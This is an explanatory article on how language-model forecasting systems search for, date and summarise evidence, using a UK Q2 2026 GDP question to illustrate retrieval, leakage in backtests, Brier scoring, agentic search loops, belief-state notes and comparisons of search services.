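# How forecasting models gather and date evidence before predicting events

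## What a forecasting model needs to know, and when

A forecasting model is a large language model that estimates the probability of a future event as a number between 0 and 1. These events include elections, interest-rate decisions, drug approvals and the next quarter's economic growth. Researchers compare the estimates with those of skilled human forecasters and with prices on prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet real money on whether something will happen.

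Unlike a person who reads the news, a language model does not learn about events after its training cutoff, the date its training text ends, yet people keep using it long afterwards. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a release in September 2026 and a training cutoff in April, so the model lacked at least four months of news on the day it came out. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, retrieval, in which the system first fetches relevant news articles and other records and the model then reasons from them to an answer.

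### The parts of a forecasting question

A usable forecasting question needs a statement that will turn out true or false, a forecast date, a rule for deciding the outcome, and a named source to apply the rule to. "Will the UK economy do well this year?" is unusable because two people could look at the same year and disagree about the answer. The forecast date, written $t_0$, is when the forecaster makes the forecast or pretends to make it, and the forecaster may use only information that was public before then. Resolution means settling the question as yes or no.

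The forecast date and the resolution date are easy to confuse with the deadline in the question. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question from 12 December 2023 about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. The question resolved yes on 14 March, before the deadline.

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called FABench, whose 287 questions all have the same forecast date, the start of 1 July 2026. One asks whether the first estimate of UK GDP growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%. GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything an economy produces. The answer comes from the estimate that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) releases on 13 August.

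The 0.6% threshold is the first-quarter growth rate as first published in ONS's *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026) on 14 May. FABench sets such thresholds by a fixed rule so that nobody who already knows the outcome can choose a threshold to fit it. Here the rule is to use the latest first-release value before the forecast date.

The words "first estimate" matter because ONS revises its figures. The August edition of ONS's *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 0.4%, which resolves the question as no. Seven weeks later, the September edition of ONS's *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026) raised the figure to 0.5%, which would also give a no. But according to ONS, the average gap between a first estimate and the final one three years later is 0.27 percentage points in either direction. An upward revision only slightly larger than that would take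 0.4% to 0.7%, the smallest published figure that exceeds 0.6%. A question about "UK growth in the second quarter" that didn't name an edition could therefore resolve as no in August and yes in 2029.

A question also needs a single source for its answer. *UK Vorläufiges BIP wächst in Q2 um 0,6% QoQ vs. 0,4% erwartet* (2026), an item published on release day by a German-language financial site, gives growth as 0.6% in its headline, against an expected 0.4%, but as 0.4% in its text. If the question had asked for "at least 0.6%", someone who settled it from the headline would have got the wrong answer.

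### A quarter that is over and a figure that is not out

The second quarter, which runs from April to June, had just ended at the forecast date. British firms had finished the quarter's production and sales, but the estimate was still six weeks away. A forecaster may use any document published by 30 June, including one about the future, but nothing published after that date, even if it describes the past.

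A lot of information was public. On 12 June ONS (2026) reported that GDP had fallen by 0.1% in April, after rising by 0.4% in February and 0.3% in March. The Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026), published on 18 June, includes minutes with a staff estimate that underlying growth had been about 0.2% in the first quarter and would stay near that rate in the second. The minutes also report that a survey index of business activity had fallen to a level indicating contraction for the first time in more than a year. On 30 June the earlier edition of ONS's *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026) kept its estimate of first-quarter growth at 0.6% and gave 13 August as the next release date. Investment Week's *UK GDP increase by 0.6% in Q1 2026 in ‘peak’ for growth* (2026), published the same morning, reported that growth might have peaked in the first quarter.

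By a rough calculation from the monthly figures, the second quarter would have come in about 0.2% above the first if output had stayed at its April level through May and June. For ONS to publish 0.7%, output had to grow by a little over 0.4% in both May and June, so a yes needed two consecutive months at least as strong as February. These estimates are only a guide because the monthly figures are rounded.

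The May figure was not yet available to the forecaster. May had ended a month earlier, but ONS did not publish its *GDP monthly estimate, UK* (2026) for May until 16 July. It showed growth of 0.1%, which ONS revised to zero in August, when it also reported growth of 0.3% for June. Anyone with the May figure would have known that June alone had to make up nearly all the shortfall.

The May release that set the threshold, and all the evidence from 12 June onwards, appeared after GPT-6 Astra's training cutoff. Without retrieval, the model would have to answer from general knowledge of how fast the UK economy grows.

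### From question to probability

Gathering evidence starts with search queries, which in FABench the model writes itself, a few keywords at a time. For the GDP question, sensible first queries would be "UK monthly GDP April 2026" and "Bank of England growth estimate second quarter". The queries go to one or more sources. Wang and colleagues provide a live search engine and a stored collection of about 20 million news pages and several hundred Wikipedia articles, all from before the forecast date.

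The next step is to check the date of each page. A search run in October 2026 may well return both the Investment Week article of 30 June, which is admissible, and Investment Week's *'Resilient' UK economy registers 0.4% growth in GDP in Q2 2026* (2026), published on 13 August, which gives the answer in its title. The two pages share an outlet and a subject, so the date is almost the only way to tell them apart. Both show a publication time, which makes the check easy. It is harder when the content at a fixed address changes. An ONS address for the monthly GDP bulletin now shows figures for September 2026, whatever it showed in June.

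The model then reads what passed the check, which often leads to another search. FABench allows up to 100 searches and page reads per question. At the end, the model returns a probability and a short rationale.

For the GDP question, a model could reasonably start with the recent record. In the table that ONS published on 30 June, growth exceeded 0.6% in one of the nine quarters since the beginning of 2024, which suggests a probability near 0.1. These are revised figures, so they only approximate the first estimates that the question is about. The April fall and the Bank's estimate lower the probability, while the run of strong months before April raises it a little. An answer of about 0.1 would be easy to defend, unlike an answer of 0.5.

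### Live tests and backtests

There are two ways to test a forecasting system. In a live test, the system forecasts events that have not resolved yet, and the researchers wait for the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard, since nobody can leak an outcome that does not exist. But the wait can last months or years. A live forecast on the GDP question would have taken 43 days to produce one result. FABench questions have a median horizon of 62 days and a maximum of 184. A developer comparing ways of writing queries cannot run many experiments at that pace. Wang and colleagues add that live scores from different periods are hard to compare, because the questions differ.

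In a backtest, a model forecasts questions that have already resolved, as though from a past date. Researchers can score the forecasts immediately and test every new model on the same questions. They can also change a single component and rerun everything to see its effect. FABench is a backtest that ran models released as late as October 2026 as though it were still 1 July.

The drawback of testing on past events is that the answers already exist in thousands of copies, and every component of the system has to keep them away from the model. A leak occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model. FABench's prompt tells the model to forecast as if it were the forecast date, but an instruction cannot undo the effect of a page the model has read. Leaks can come from wrong dates, pages updated later, and search rankings that reflect what became important afterwards. They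 can also come from the model's own memory, so the forecast date should fall after the training cutoff of every model in the test. Paleka and colleagues warn, however, that stated cutoffs are not fully reliable.

Leaks exaggerate a system's skill most on questions with surprising outcomes, which are also the hardest for a good forecaster. If the evidence available before the event pointed the wrong way, a leak turns a bad miss into a perfect forecast. A leak would hardly matter on the GDP question, because a careful forecaster was already near 0.1 and seeing the August headline would only move that to 0.

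### Scoring a probability

A single probability is never simply right or wrong unless it is 0 or 1. The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability for question $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no, and $N$ is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. For example, a forecaster might say 0.1 on the GDP question, which resolves no, and 0.7 and 0.4 on two other questions, which resolve yes. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, and the Brier score is their mean, about 0.153. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

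Squaring the error rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes the true probability is $q$ but reports $p$, the expected score on that question is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when $p = q$, so reporting $q$ is the unique best policy. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. Absolute error rewards exaggeration instead, because its expected value is smallest at a report of 0 or 1 whenever $q \neq 1/2$.

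Squared probabilities are awkward to read, though, and Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed a rescaled version, the Brier Index:

$$BI = 100\left(1 - \sqrt{BS}\right)$$

Higher is better, a perfect forecaster scores 100, and the one who always says 0.5 scores 50. The forecaster with the three questions gets $100(1 - \sqrt{0.153})$, or about 61. On ForecastBench, a benchmark that Kučinskas and Bastani help to run, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) had a Brier score of 0.086, which gives an index of 70.6. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. A forecaster who gave 0.51 to everything that happened and 0.49 to everything that did not would lean the right way every time and still score only 51. Scores on different sets of questions are also not directly comparable.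 The best model on FABench scored 58.4, but it answered different questions from the superforecasters, so the gap between their scores is weak evidence of who forecasts better.

Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was also strictly proper, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. With a single question, the index is just the absolute error reversed so that higher is better, and it rewards exaggeration in the same way. They calculate that this distortion almost disappears by ten independent questions. The index always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score because the square root is taken after averaging.

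Calibration differs from accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% probability happen, and likewise for every other probability. This can only be measured over many questions, and researchers usually summarize the mismatch as the expected calibration error. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* contrasts calibration with discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that do happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating. For example, 178 of the 287 FABench questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who answered 0.62 to every question would be almost perfectly calibrated and would have a Brier Index of 51.5.

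## From a question to search queries and a set of notes

Forecasting systems research a question through either fixed retrieval or agentic search. In fixed retrieval, the designer sets the search steps in advance and the forecasting model sees only the results. In agentic search, the model runs the search itself and chooses each query based on what it has already read. Fixed retrieval came first, and agentic systems still reuse most of its parts.

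### Fixed retrieval

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues built an early pipeline of this kind in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). GPT-4 writes the queries and makes the forecasts, while the cheaper GPT-3.5 does most of the reading.

| Step | Input | Output | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write queries | Question and background | Search queries | GPT-4; six queries from two prompts, plus the question itself |
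| Search the news | Queries and a date range | Articles | Google News and NewsCatcher; top 10 English-language articles per query from each |
| Rate relevance | Question, plus each article's title and first 250 words | A rating from 1 to 6 | GPT-3.5; articles rated 3 or lower drop out |
| Summarize | Question, background and article | At most 100 words | GPT-3.5; overlong articles lose their ends |
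| Forecast | Question, resolution rule and the 15 most relevant summaries | Six probabilities | Three from GPT-4, three from a version with extra training on good forecasts |
| Combine | Six probabilities | One probability | An average that halves the weight of the forecast furthest from the median |

The pipeline built by Halawi and colleagues uses two prompts to generate search queries because the resulting sets of queries overlapped little. For a question about an election, asking the model directly for queries leads to searches for polls, while asking it for sub-questions first also leads to searches about campaign finances, economic indicators and geopolitical events.

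The best forecasting prompt has GPT-4 first restate the question, then list reasons for no and for yes, rate the strength of each, and give an initial probability. The model then checks whether it was too confident or not confident enough, considers how often such events happen, and gives a final answer.

Halawi and colleagues used 840 older questions to choose how many summaries the model should read. They tried 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 summaries, sorted by relevance or by date. Fifteen summaries sorted by relevance gave the lowest Brier score, and 20 did about as well.

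The weak point is that GPT-4 writes every query before it has read a single article. If an article raises a new question, the pipeline has no step for looking up the answer. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning*, write the difference as two sequences, which in simplified form are:

$$\text{fixed: } (P,\; o_{\text{all}},\; a) \qquad\qquad \text{agentic: } (P,\; a_1,\; o_1,\; a_2,\; o_2,\; \dots,\; a_T)$$

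Here $P$ is the question, each $o$ is text returned by a search, and each $a$ is something the model writes. In the fixed sequence, all the text arrives at once and the model writes once. In the agentic sequence, every $a_i$ except the last contains reasoning and a request to a search tool. The model can use everything up to $o_i$ when it writes $a_{i+1}$.

### Searching in a loop

An agentic forecaster needs very few tools. The one that Cai and colleagues use has two. The first sends up to five queries at once to a search engine. The second opens a page and summarizes it for a stated purpose, such as "find the reasons for the fall".

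Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a full loop. His system is the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, or BLF, and each step goes as follows:

1. The model reads the instructions, the question, the forecast date and the record of all earlier steps.
2. In a single output, it updates its notes and picks one action. It can search the web, read pages from an earlier search, open a given address, fetch a data series, or submit a forecast.
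3. The program carries out the action and removes web results that seem to contain information from after the forecast date.
4. The program adds the notes, the action and the result to the record, and the next step begins.

The model can submit as soon as it has enough evidence. Otherwise the program ends the run after 10 steps or 10 minutes and uses the last probability in the notes as the forecast. The notes run one step behind the search results, so the final search doesn't affect a forecast made this way. Murphy avoids this in a later experiment by reserving the last step for a submission.

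In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the model stops researching and submits its forecast when it judges that more research is unlikely to change the forecast much. This is the right test in principle, but the model has to apply it without knowing what the next search would find.

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that agentic search led to better forecasts than a fixed pipeline of three queries with both of the search services they tried.

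### A search sequence for the GDP question

The earlier example, whether the first estimate of second-quarter UK growth would exceed 0.6%, shows where the difference comes from. The sequence below is invented for illustration. It starts with the data series and then turns to news, the order Murphy's prompts encourage for questions about economic data.

| Step | Action | What the result could show | What to find out next |
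|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch UK GDP growth as published by 30 June | Growth rarely exceeds 0.6%, and output fell in April | Why did output fall in April? |
| 2 | Search "UK GDP April 2026 fall reasons" | One industry, say car making, caused most of the fall | Has car making recovered? |
| 3 | Search "UK car production May 2026" | Factories have reopened, or they have not | Did the rest of the economy grow? |
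| 4 | Search "UK business activity survey June 2026" | Firms report growth or contraction | Do economists read the evidence the same way? |
| 5 | Search "Bank of England second quarter growth estimate" | An expert estimate that draws on similar evidence | Nothing likely to move the forecast much |
| 6 | Submit | | |

A fixed pipeline could easily send the queries in steps 4 and 5, since a good list of sub-questions would include business surveys and the central bank. It could also find the April figure. But it could not send the queries in steps 2 and 3, because they depend on search results showing that output fell in April and which industry was responsible, and the pipeline writes all its queries before searching. It would pass on some articles about the fall, and the forecaster would learn the cause only if one of them happened to explain it.

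The missing searches could change the forecast in either direction. If the fall came from weak demand across the economy, a yes would be even less likely. If it came from a temporary factory shutdown, a rebound in May would be more likely, and a yes required two strong months in a row. The loss from omitting these searches would be small here because the forecast was already near 0.1, but it would be larger on a question that the follow-up search could answer.

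### Notes between searches

The record of a long run fills up with search results, many of them repetitive or irrelevant, and models use long, cluttered text less reliably than short text. Murphy therefore has the model keep notes, which he calls a belief state. The notes contain a probability, a confidence level (low, medium or high), the main evidence for and against, and open questions. With each update, the model also writes down why the probability changed.

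After step 1 of the GDP example, the notes might give a probability of 0.08 with medium confidence. They would list the strong growth in February and March as evidence for a yes, and the fall in April as evidence against. The open question would be whether the fall was temporary, which leads to the next query.

Murphy publishes the trace of one real run, on whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. The model's probability started at 0.50. It fell to 0.05 after the first search, on the grounds that attempts to rename places usually fail. It then rose to 0.65 when the model found that the president had signed an order and that Google Maps had already changed its label.

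The probability stayed at 0.65 through seven steps of inconclusive searching. The model then submitted 0.28, on the grounds that WorldAtlas uses static map images and that such sites take years to update. The site did not make the change in time, so the late correction improved the forecast. Murphy notes that the correction didn't come from a new search result. The model had already seen signs that the maps were static, but combined them only at the end. If the program had stopped the run just before the submission, the forecast would have been 0.65. So the notes do not guarantee that the model gives proper weight to what it has read.

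Murphy tested whether the notes help by running the same loop with and without them on about 400 ForecastBench questions, averaging five runs per question. Half of the questions came from prediction markets and half from data series. The prompt for market questions included the current market price.

| Model | Brier Index without notes | Change with notes (95% interval) | Change on market questions |
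|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 (2.0 to 4.3) | +5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 (1.1 to 3.0) | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 (−0.9 to 0.0) | −0.6 |

The notes clearly helped the two Gemini models. For GPT-5.4 the interval just reaches zero, so the experiment does not show an effect, and any effect is probably a small loss. Murphy does not know why the models differ. The notes also made separate runs of the Gemini models agree much more closely on market questions. The typical spread between runs fell from 0.094 to 0.030 with Gemini 3.1 Pro but rose slightly with GPT-5.4.

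Nearly all of the gain came from market questions, where the model started with a good forecast in its prompt. Repeating the market price would have scored 81.5 on these questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 without notes, so its research made the forecast worse than the price it started from. With notes it scored 84.2. Writing down a probability may therefore help partly by stopping the model from moving away from a good starting forecast for poor reasons. The experiment can't distinguish this effect from better searching or reasoning. It also provides little evidence about questions without a market price, where the change was 0.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about zero for Gemini 3 Flash.

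Despite the system's name, the model does not calculate its new probability with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It just writes down a new number. Murphy also tested a version that does the arithmetic:

$$\log\frac{b_T}{1-b_T} = \log\frac{b_0}{1-b_0} + \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \log\frac{r_t(\text{yes})+0.5}{r_t(\text{no})+0.5}$$

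Here $b_0$ is the starting probability and $b_T$ the final one. For each search result, a model rates from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the answer were going to be yes, $r_t(\text{yes})$, and if it were going to be no, $r_t(\text{no})$. The factor $\alpha$ is below 1 because search results often repeat the same evidence, which the sum would otherwise count several times. With $\alpha = 0.35$, for example, a result rated 8 for yes and 4 for no raises a probability of 0.10 to about 0.12.

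On 80 questions, the best version of this formula had a Brier Index of 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the model's own updates and 63.1 for the starting probability alone. The formula did worse than the model's own updates even though Murphy chose $\alpha$ on the same 80 questions, which favors the formula. The ratings only roughly approximate real likelihoods, so the result is stronger evidence against this way of obtaining likelihoods than against Bayes' rule.

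### Reading budgets and what summaries lose

No system reads everything it finds. In BLF, a web search returns up to ten results. The program adds only short extracts from them to the record and saves the full pages as files. The main model uses the extracts to choose which files to open, and a cheaper model reads those files and summarizes them, following the main model's instructions. If the main model opened every file, ten searches with ten results each would take 100 summaries. Murphy puts the cost of a full evaluation at about $250 for five runs on each of 400 questions, or roughly 12 cents per run.

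A forecasting model can miss a decisive fact at several stages. If the fact is missing from the extract, the model may never open the page. The pipeline of Halawi and colleagues rates articles on their first 250 words, so it may reject an article that opens with something else and mentions the fact later. They found that rating articles this way cut the cost by 70% and still picked out the relevant ones well. The pipeline's 100-word summary may also leave the fact out.

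The summary instructions may matter more. Of the five summary prompts tested, the best gave a Brier score of 0.193 and the second best 0.201. Other settings varied at random during this test, so some of the gap may be noise.

Murphy's results suggest that good summaries lose little on average. In the experiment with Bayes' rule, the text from one search step averaged 7,571 characters, and summaries written for the question averaged 798. In the closest comparison, the formula scored 64.9 with the full text and 65.1 with the summaries.

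He also tested a version of BLF that keeps only the notes and the latest search result. It scored 75.1 on 92 questions, compared with 72.7 for the version that keeps the whole record. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.2 to 4.4, so discarding the old text may have helped and is unlikely to have done much harm.

Chai and colleagues leave the timing of this to the model. Their agent has a tool called "fold", which it typically uses after finishing one line of inquiry. The model writes down its current forecast, the evidence so far, what it has searched for and what remains to be done, and the program then deletes the raw search results. New evidence goes at the end of the existing list, while the new forecast and task list replace the old ones.

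On 126 Polymarket questions, this lowered the Brier score of an open model, Qwen3.6, from 0.221 to 0.193 without extra training. The comparison does not separate the effect of writing notes from the effect of deleting text.

These averages can hide serious losses on individual questions. A summary keeps what seems relevant when the model writes it. In the GDP example, a summary of the April release might keep the size of the fall and drop the paragraph on car making, which becomes relevant only one step later. The model could reread that paragraph if it still had the page, but with only the summary it must first detect that something is missing.

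### Several searchers on one question

Two runs of the same agent on the same question can end up far apart, because a different first query leads to different pages and then to different follow-up searches. In the WorldAtlas example, the five runs had a standard deviation of 0.20. The simplest remedy is to average them. For $K$ runs with probabilities $p_k$, average $\bar p$ and outcome $y$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-y)^2 = (\bar p-y)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2$$

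The left side is the average Brier score of the single runs, and the first term on the right is the score of the averaged forecast. Averaging the forecasts therefore improves on the runs' average score by exactly the spread between the runs, but the best run can still score better. The five WorldAtlas forecasts averaged 0.57, which gave a squared error of 0.32, while the run that noticed the static maps had an error of 0.08.

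The AIA Forecaster, built at Bridgewater AIA Labs, tries to recover this kind of minority insight. It runs ten independent agents and passes their reasoning to another model, the supervisor. The supervisor identifies points on which the agents disagree, such as how often an event has happened in the past, and runs its own searches to settle them. It then gives a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. The new forecast replaces the average of the agents' ten forecasts only if that confidence is high.

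Alur and colleagues compared several ways of combining the ten forecasts on 498 ForecastBench questions. A single run chosen at random had a Brier score of 0.1182, the plain average 0.1140, and the supervisor 0.1125. A supervisor that read the forecasts but could not search scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, and one that had to pick the best of the ten scored 0.1191. Alur and colleagues found that models given only the forecasts focus too much on outliers.

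The full supervisor beats the average by only about 0.2 points on the Brier Index. That is smaller than the gap between two figures that Alur and colleagues give for a single run without any combining, 0.1182 and 0.1199. Single runs vary more than averages, so the gain may still be real, but the evidence for it is rather weak.

Murphy tried the same kind of supervisor in preliminary tests on his own ForecastBench questions and found it worse than a plain average, but he gives no scores. He describes a final model that receives each run's reasoning but not its probability, and he doesn't mention a rule for discarding updates of low or medium confidence. If he had no such rule, that may explain why the two results differ, since the rule limits the damage a mistaken supervisor can do. For now, the plain average is the safer choice, and anyone who adds a supervisor should test it against that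 average.

Averaging also wastes effort, because independent agents often repeat each other's searches. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, try to avoid this by dividing the work in advance. A planner first runs a few searches to get an overview, then writes two to four assignments. Each takes a different angle, such as the historical record, the underlying causes, the latest indicators or the reasons why the obvious answer could be wrong. Separate agents, called solvers, carry out the assignments in parallel. An aggregator compares their reports, searches again where they conflict, and writes the final answer.

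On the GDP question, one solver might study how often first estimates exceed 0.6%, another the business surveys for May and June, and a third the reasons for the April fall. The planner can assign the third topic only because it searches before it plans. If it worked from the question alone, it would miss the April fall, as a fixed pipeline would.

Chai, Zheng and colleagues tested the design on 80 multiple-choice questions from Polymarket, with GPT-5.4 in every role. They scored the chosen answers from 0 to 100, not the probabilities. The planned team scored 65.0 and used an average of 47 rounds of tool calls per question. Five independent runs with a majority vote scored 62.3 and used 81 rounds. The team used far fewer rounds, but the difference in score amounts to about two questions out of 80. The scores also don't show whether the team would give better probabilities.

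On a second set of 61 questions from the FutureX benchmark, the planned team had a higher weighted score than five runs with a vote, 39.5 against 36.8. The five runs with a vote did better on the two easier levels, where the system chooses from a list of options, while the team did better on the two harder levels, which include questions that require linking several facts and questions with numerical answers. Only 27 of the 61 questions were at the harder levels.

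## Where the evidence comes from: search services, news collections and data series

A query for "UK monthly GDP April 2026" can go to a web search engine, a news archive or a database of official statistics. All three could show that output fell in April, but they return different amounts of text and attach different dates to it. For a live forecast, the main concerns are what a source covers and how quickly it adds new information. A backtest also requires knowing when each item became public.

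| Source | What it returns | Coverage and freshness | Date attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| General search engine (Google, Brave) | Links with short extracts | Most of the public web; minutes to days behind | The engine's estimate, often missing |
| Search service for AI agents (Tavily, Parallel, Exa) | Page text, or passages picked for the query | Much of the web; varies by service | Publication date for some results or none |
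| News interface (AskNews, NewsCatcher) | Articles or summaries | Outlets the service follows; minutes to hours | Publication time |
| CC-News | Full pages saved by a crawler | News sites the crawler visits; about a day | Capture date |
| GDELT | Coded records of reported events, with links | News in many languages; about 15 minutes | Time at which GDELT processed the article |
| Wikipedia revisions | An article as it stood at a past moment | Background; minutes to years behind events | Exact time of each edit |
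| Public forums (Reddit) | Posts and comments | Opinion and early reports; immediate | Time of posting, though authors can edit later |
| Official statistics | Data series | Weeks or months after the period | Period measured; release date often separate |
| Market data | Prices | Seconds to a day | Time of the trade |
| Company filings (the US database EDGAR) | Full reports and announcements | Listed companies, on legal deadlines | Time at which the regulator accepted the filing |

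### Four search services on the same questions

General search engines show a sentence or two from each page, which is enough for people who will click on a link. Services for AI agents return longer passages, so the model may not need to open the page. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four services returned for 150 open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. They searched every two days for two weeks in September 2026 and gave every service the same starting queries. After the events, Google's model Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from each service's stored results.

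| Service | How it searches | Relevant results | Results with a date | Price per 1,000 requests | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serper | Passes on Google's results | 42% | 55% | $1 | 0.255 |
| Tavily | Picks page text for the query | 66% | 0% | $16 | 0.218 |
| Parallel | Picks page text for the query | 56% | 56% | $5 | 0.212 |
| Exa | Searches its own index by meaning | 51% | 39% | $15 | 0.213 |

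Serper did significantly worse than Tavily, while the other three were too close to rank. The best and worst services differed by 0.043, compared with 0.027 between the best and worst of four models that all used Tavily's results.

The design probably exaggerates Serper's weakness. The model could not open pages and read only the text that the services supplied, which hurts most when that text is a short extract. An agent that opens pages might close much of the gap. The relevance figures are also only a rough guide, because they count a result as relevant if its title and extract contain at least a third of the question's main words. This puts Exa at a disadvantage, since it looks for pages that express the same idea in other words.

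The services mostly found different pages, and four in five web addresses came from only one service. For one question at one collection time, a single service returned about 40 addresses, while all four together returned 133. Results also changed quickly, and 71% of the addresses were new at the second collection. Some of that change must come from the queries, which a model rewrote each time, but a forecaster who searches only once will still miss many pages.

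In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested one GPT-5.4 agent on 100 difficult factual questions, not forecasts, and changed only the search service. The agent could also open pages. It answered 25 questions correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. With 100 questions, the true accuracy rates could still differ by several points in either direction.

The evidence behind those similar scores differed. Brave's search results alone contained enough to answer 30 of the questions, compared with 16 for each of the other services. Brave also returned the most text, about three times as much as Firecrawl. The agent partly made up for Firecrawl's thinner results by opening pages more often, for 81% of questions compared with 65% with Brave.

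At least one of the three runs was correct on 44 questions, but choosing the correct run required knowing the answer. Three runs with the same service would also include a correct answer on more questions than one run would, so the count is weak evidence for combining services.

### Why BLF uses Brave

Murphy chose Brave for backtesting BLF because it can restrict results to pages dated before the forecast date and because he could get the full text of the pages. He also briefly tried Perplexity, AskNews, Exa, Serper and Tavily, but each had at least one of three problems: a missing or unreliable date filter, extracts without the full page, or a high price. He reports that having only extracts made the forecasts worse, but he gives no scores and doesn't say which services had which problems. His account is useful to someone building a backtest, but it doesn't rank the services by quality.

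Tao and colleagues describe limits in the date filters of three search services. Tavily accepts a latest date but attaches no dates to its results, so nobody can check whether the filter worked. Parallel can only exclude pages older than a given date, whereas a backtest needs to exclude newer ones. Even with Brave's filter, BLF still checks each result for later information.

### Metaculus's comparisons of bots

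The date filter hardly matters in a live tournament, so the tournament tests the search itself more cleanly. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs its own bots in such tournaments with a common prompt. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) compares eleven bots that all used the model DeepSeek-R1 but researched the questions differently. The tournament had 297 scored questions. Scores measure accuracy relative to the other participants, with 0 as the average.

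The bot with Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.47 points per question, with a 95% interval from −2.04 to 8.99. The bot with AskNews averaged 3.23, with an interval from −0.29 to 6.76. Metaculus concludes that no search provider is clearly better than another and that noise could explain the differences.

That conclusion is fair for the two leaders but a little too strong for the whole group. The AskNews interval did not overlap with those of two Exa setups and one setup that used Gemini's built-in search, which is some evidence that these three did worse. But it did overlap with the interval of the bot that did no research, so the test could not clearly separate searching from not searching and had little chance of separating two good search services.

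Earlier tournaments gave similar results. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's summary of its own analyses, no service had a consistent advantage across three tournaments in 2025, and the leader changed from one to the next. These comparisons test both the services and the language models involved in the search. Wilson and Bash describe an Exa bot from early 2025 in which GPT-4o chose the searches and filters and summarized the results. The Perplexity bot used Sonar Pro, which is itself a language model that searches. If the Exa bot did badly, the cause could be poor queries from GPT-4o.

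Metaculus's summary recommends combining two or three services. Its main evidence is a fall 2025 survey of 39 bot makers, in which the number of research sources correlated with the bot's score at 0.42. In the next survey, *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* (2026), the correlation was only 0.19 among 42 bots, which could easily be chance. People who connect several services may also work harder on everything else. The low overlap between services is a better reason to combine them than either correlation.

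### Archives, encyclopedias and forums

CC-News is a continuous crawl of news sites by the nonprofit Common Crawl. Wang and colleagues took the news pages in FABench's stored collection from it. The main advantage of such a crawl is that it records when each page was captured. A page saved on 20 June was public that day, whatever date the publisher printed on it. The drawback is that an article published on 29 June but captured on 2 July is missing from an archive for 1 July, although a forecaster could have read it by then.

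GDELT, a project that monitors news worldwide, converts articles into records of who did what to whom and where, so a program can count protests in a country week by week. To read an article, the program must follow the link in the record, and the page may have changed or disappeared.

Wikipedia is good for background, such as how a court works or who has held an office. Alur and colleagues found that search services usually return the current version of an article even when the request specifies a past date. Murphy, like Wang and colleagues, avoids this problem by asking Wikipedia directly for the last revision before the forecast date. Murphy's system uses this method for questions about chess ratings, which are resolved using a table in a Wikipedia article.

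Forum posts have exact timestamps and can appear very early, but they mix eyewitness reports with guesses, and their vote counts keep changing after the forecast date. Tao and colleagues mention a benchmark, Hindcast, that relies on a frozen archive of Reddit. Company filings are much easier to date. When a US company corrects a filing, it submits an amendment with its own acceptance time, and the original stays available.

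### How a source ranks its documents

Few models read past the first ten or twenty results, so the ranking decides what counts as evidence. There are two main methods. Keyword ranking scores a document by the query words it contains, and its standard formula is BM25:

$$\text{BM25}(Q,d)=\sum_{w\in Q}\ln\!\left(\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}+1\right)\cdot\frac{f_{w,d}\,(k+1)}{f_{w,d}+k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

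Here $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, $n_w$ the number that contain the word $w$, and $f_{w,d}$ the number of times $w$ appears in document $d$. The document's length is $|d|$, and $L$ is the average length. The constants $k$ and $b$ are usually about 1.2 and 0.75.

The logarithm gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 20 million articles, a word that appears in 2 million of them has a weight of about 2.3, and one that appears in 2,000 has about 9.2. The fraction limits the effect of repetition. It is 1 for a word that appears once in a document of average length, and only about 1.96 for a word that appears ten times.

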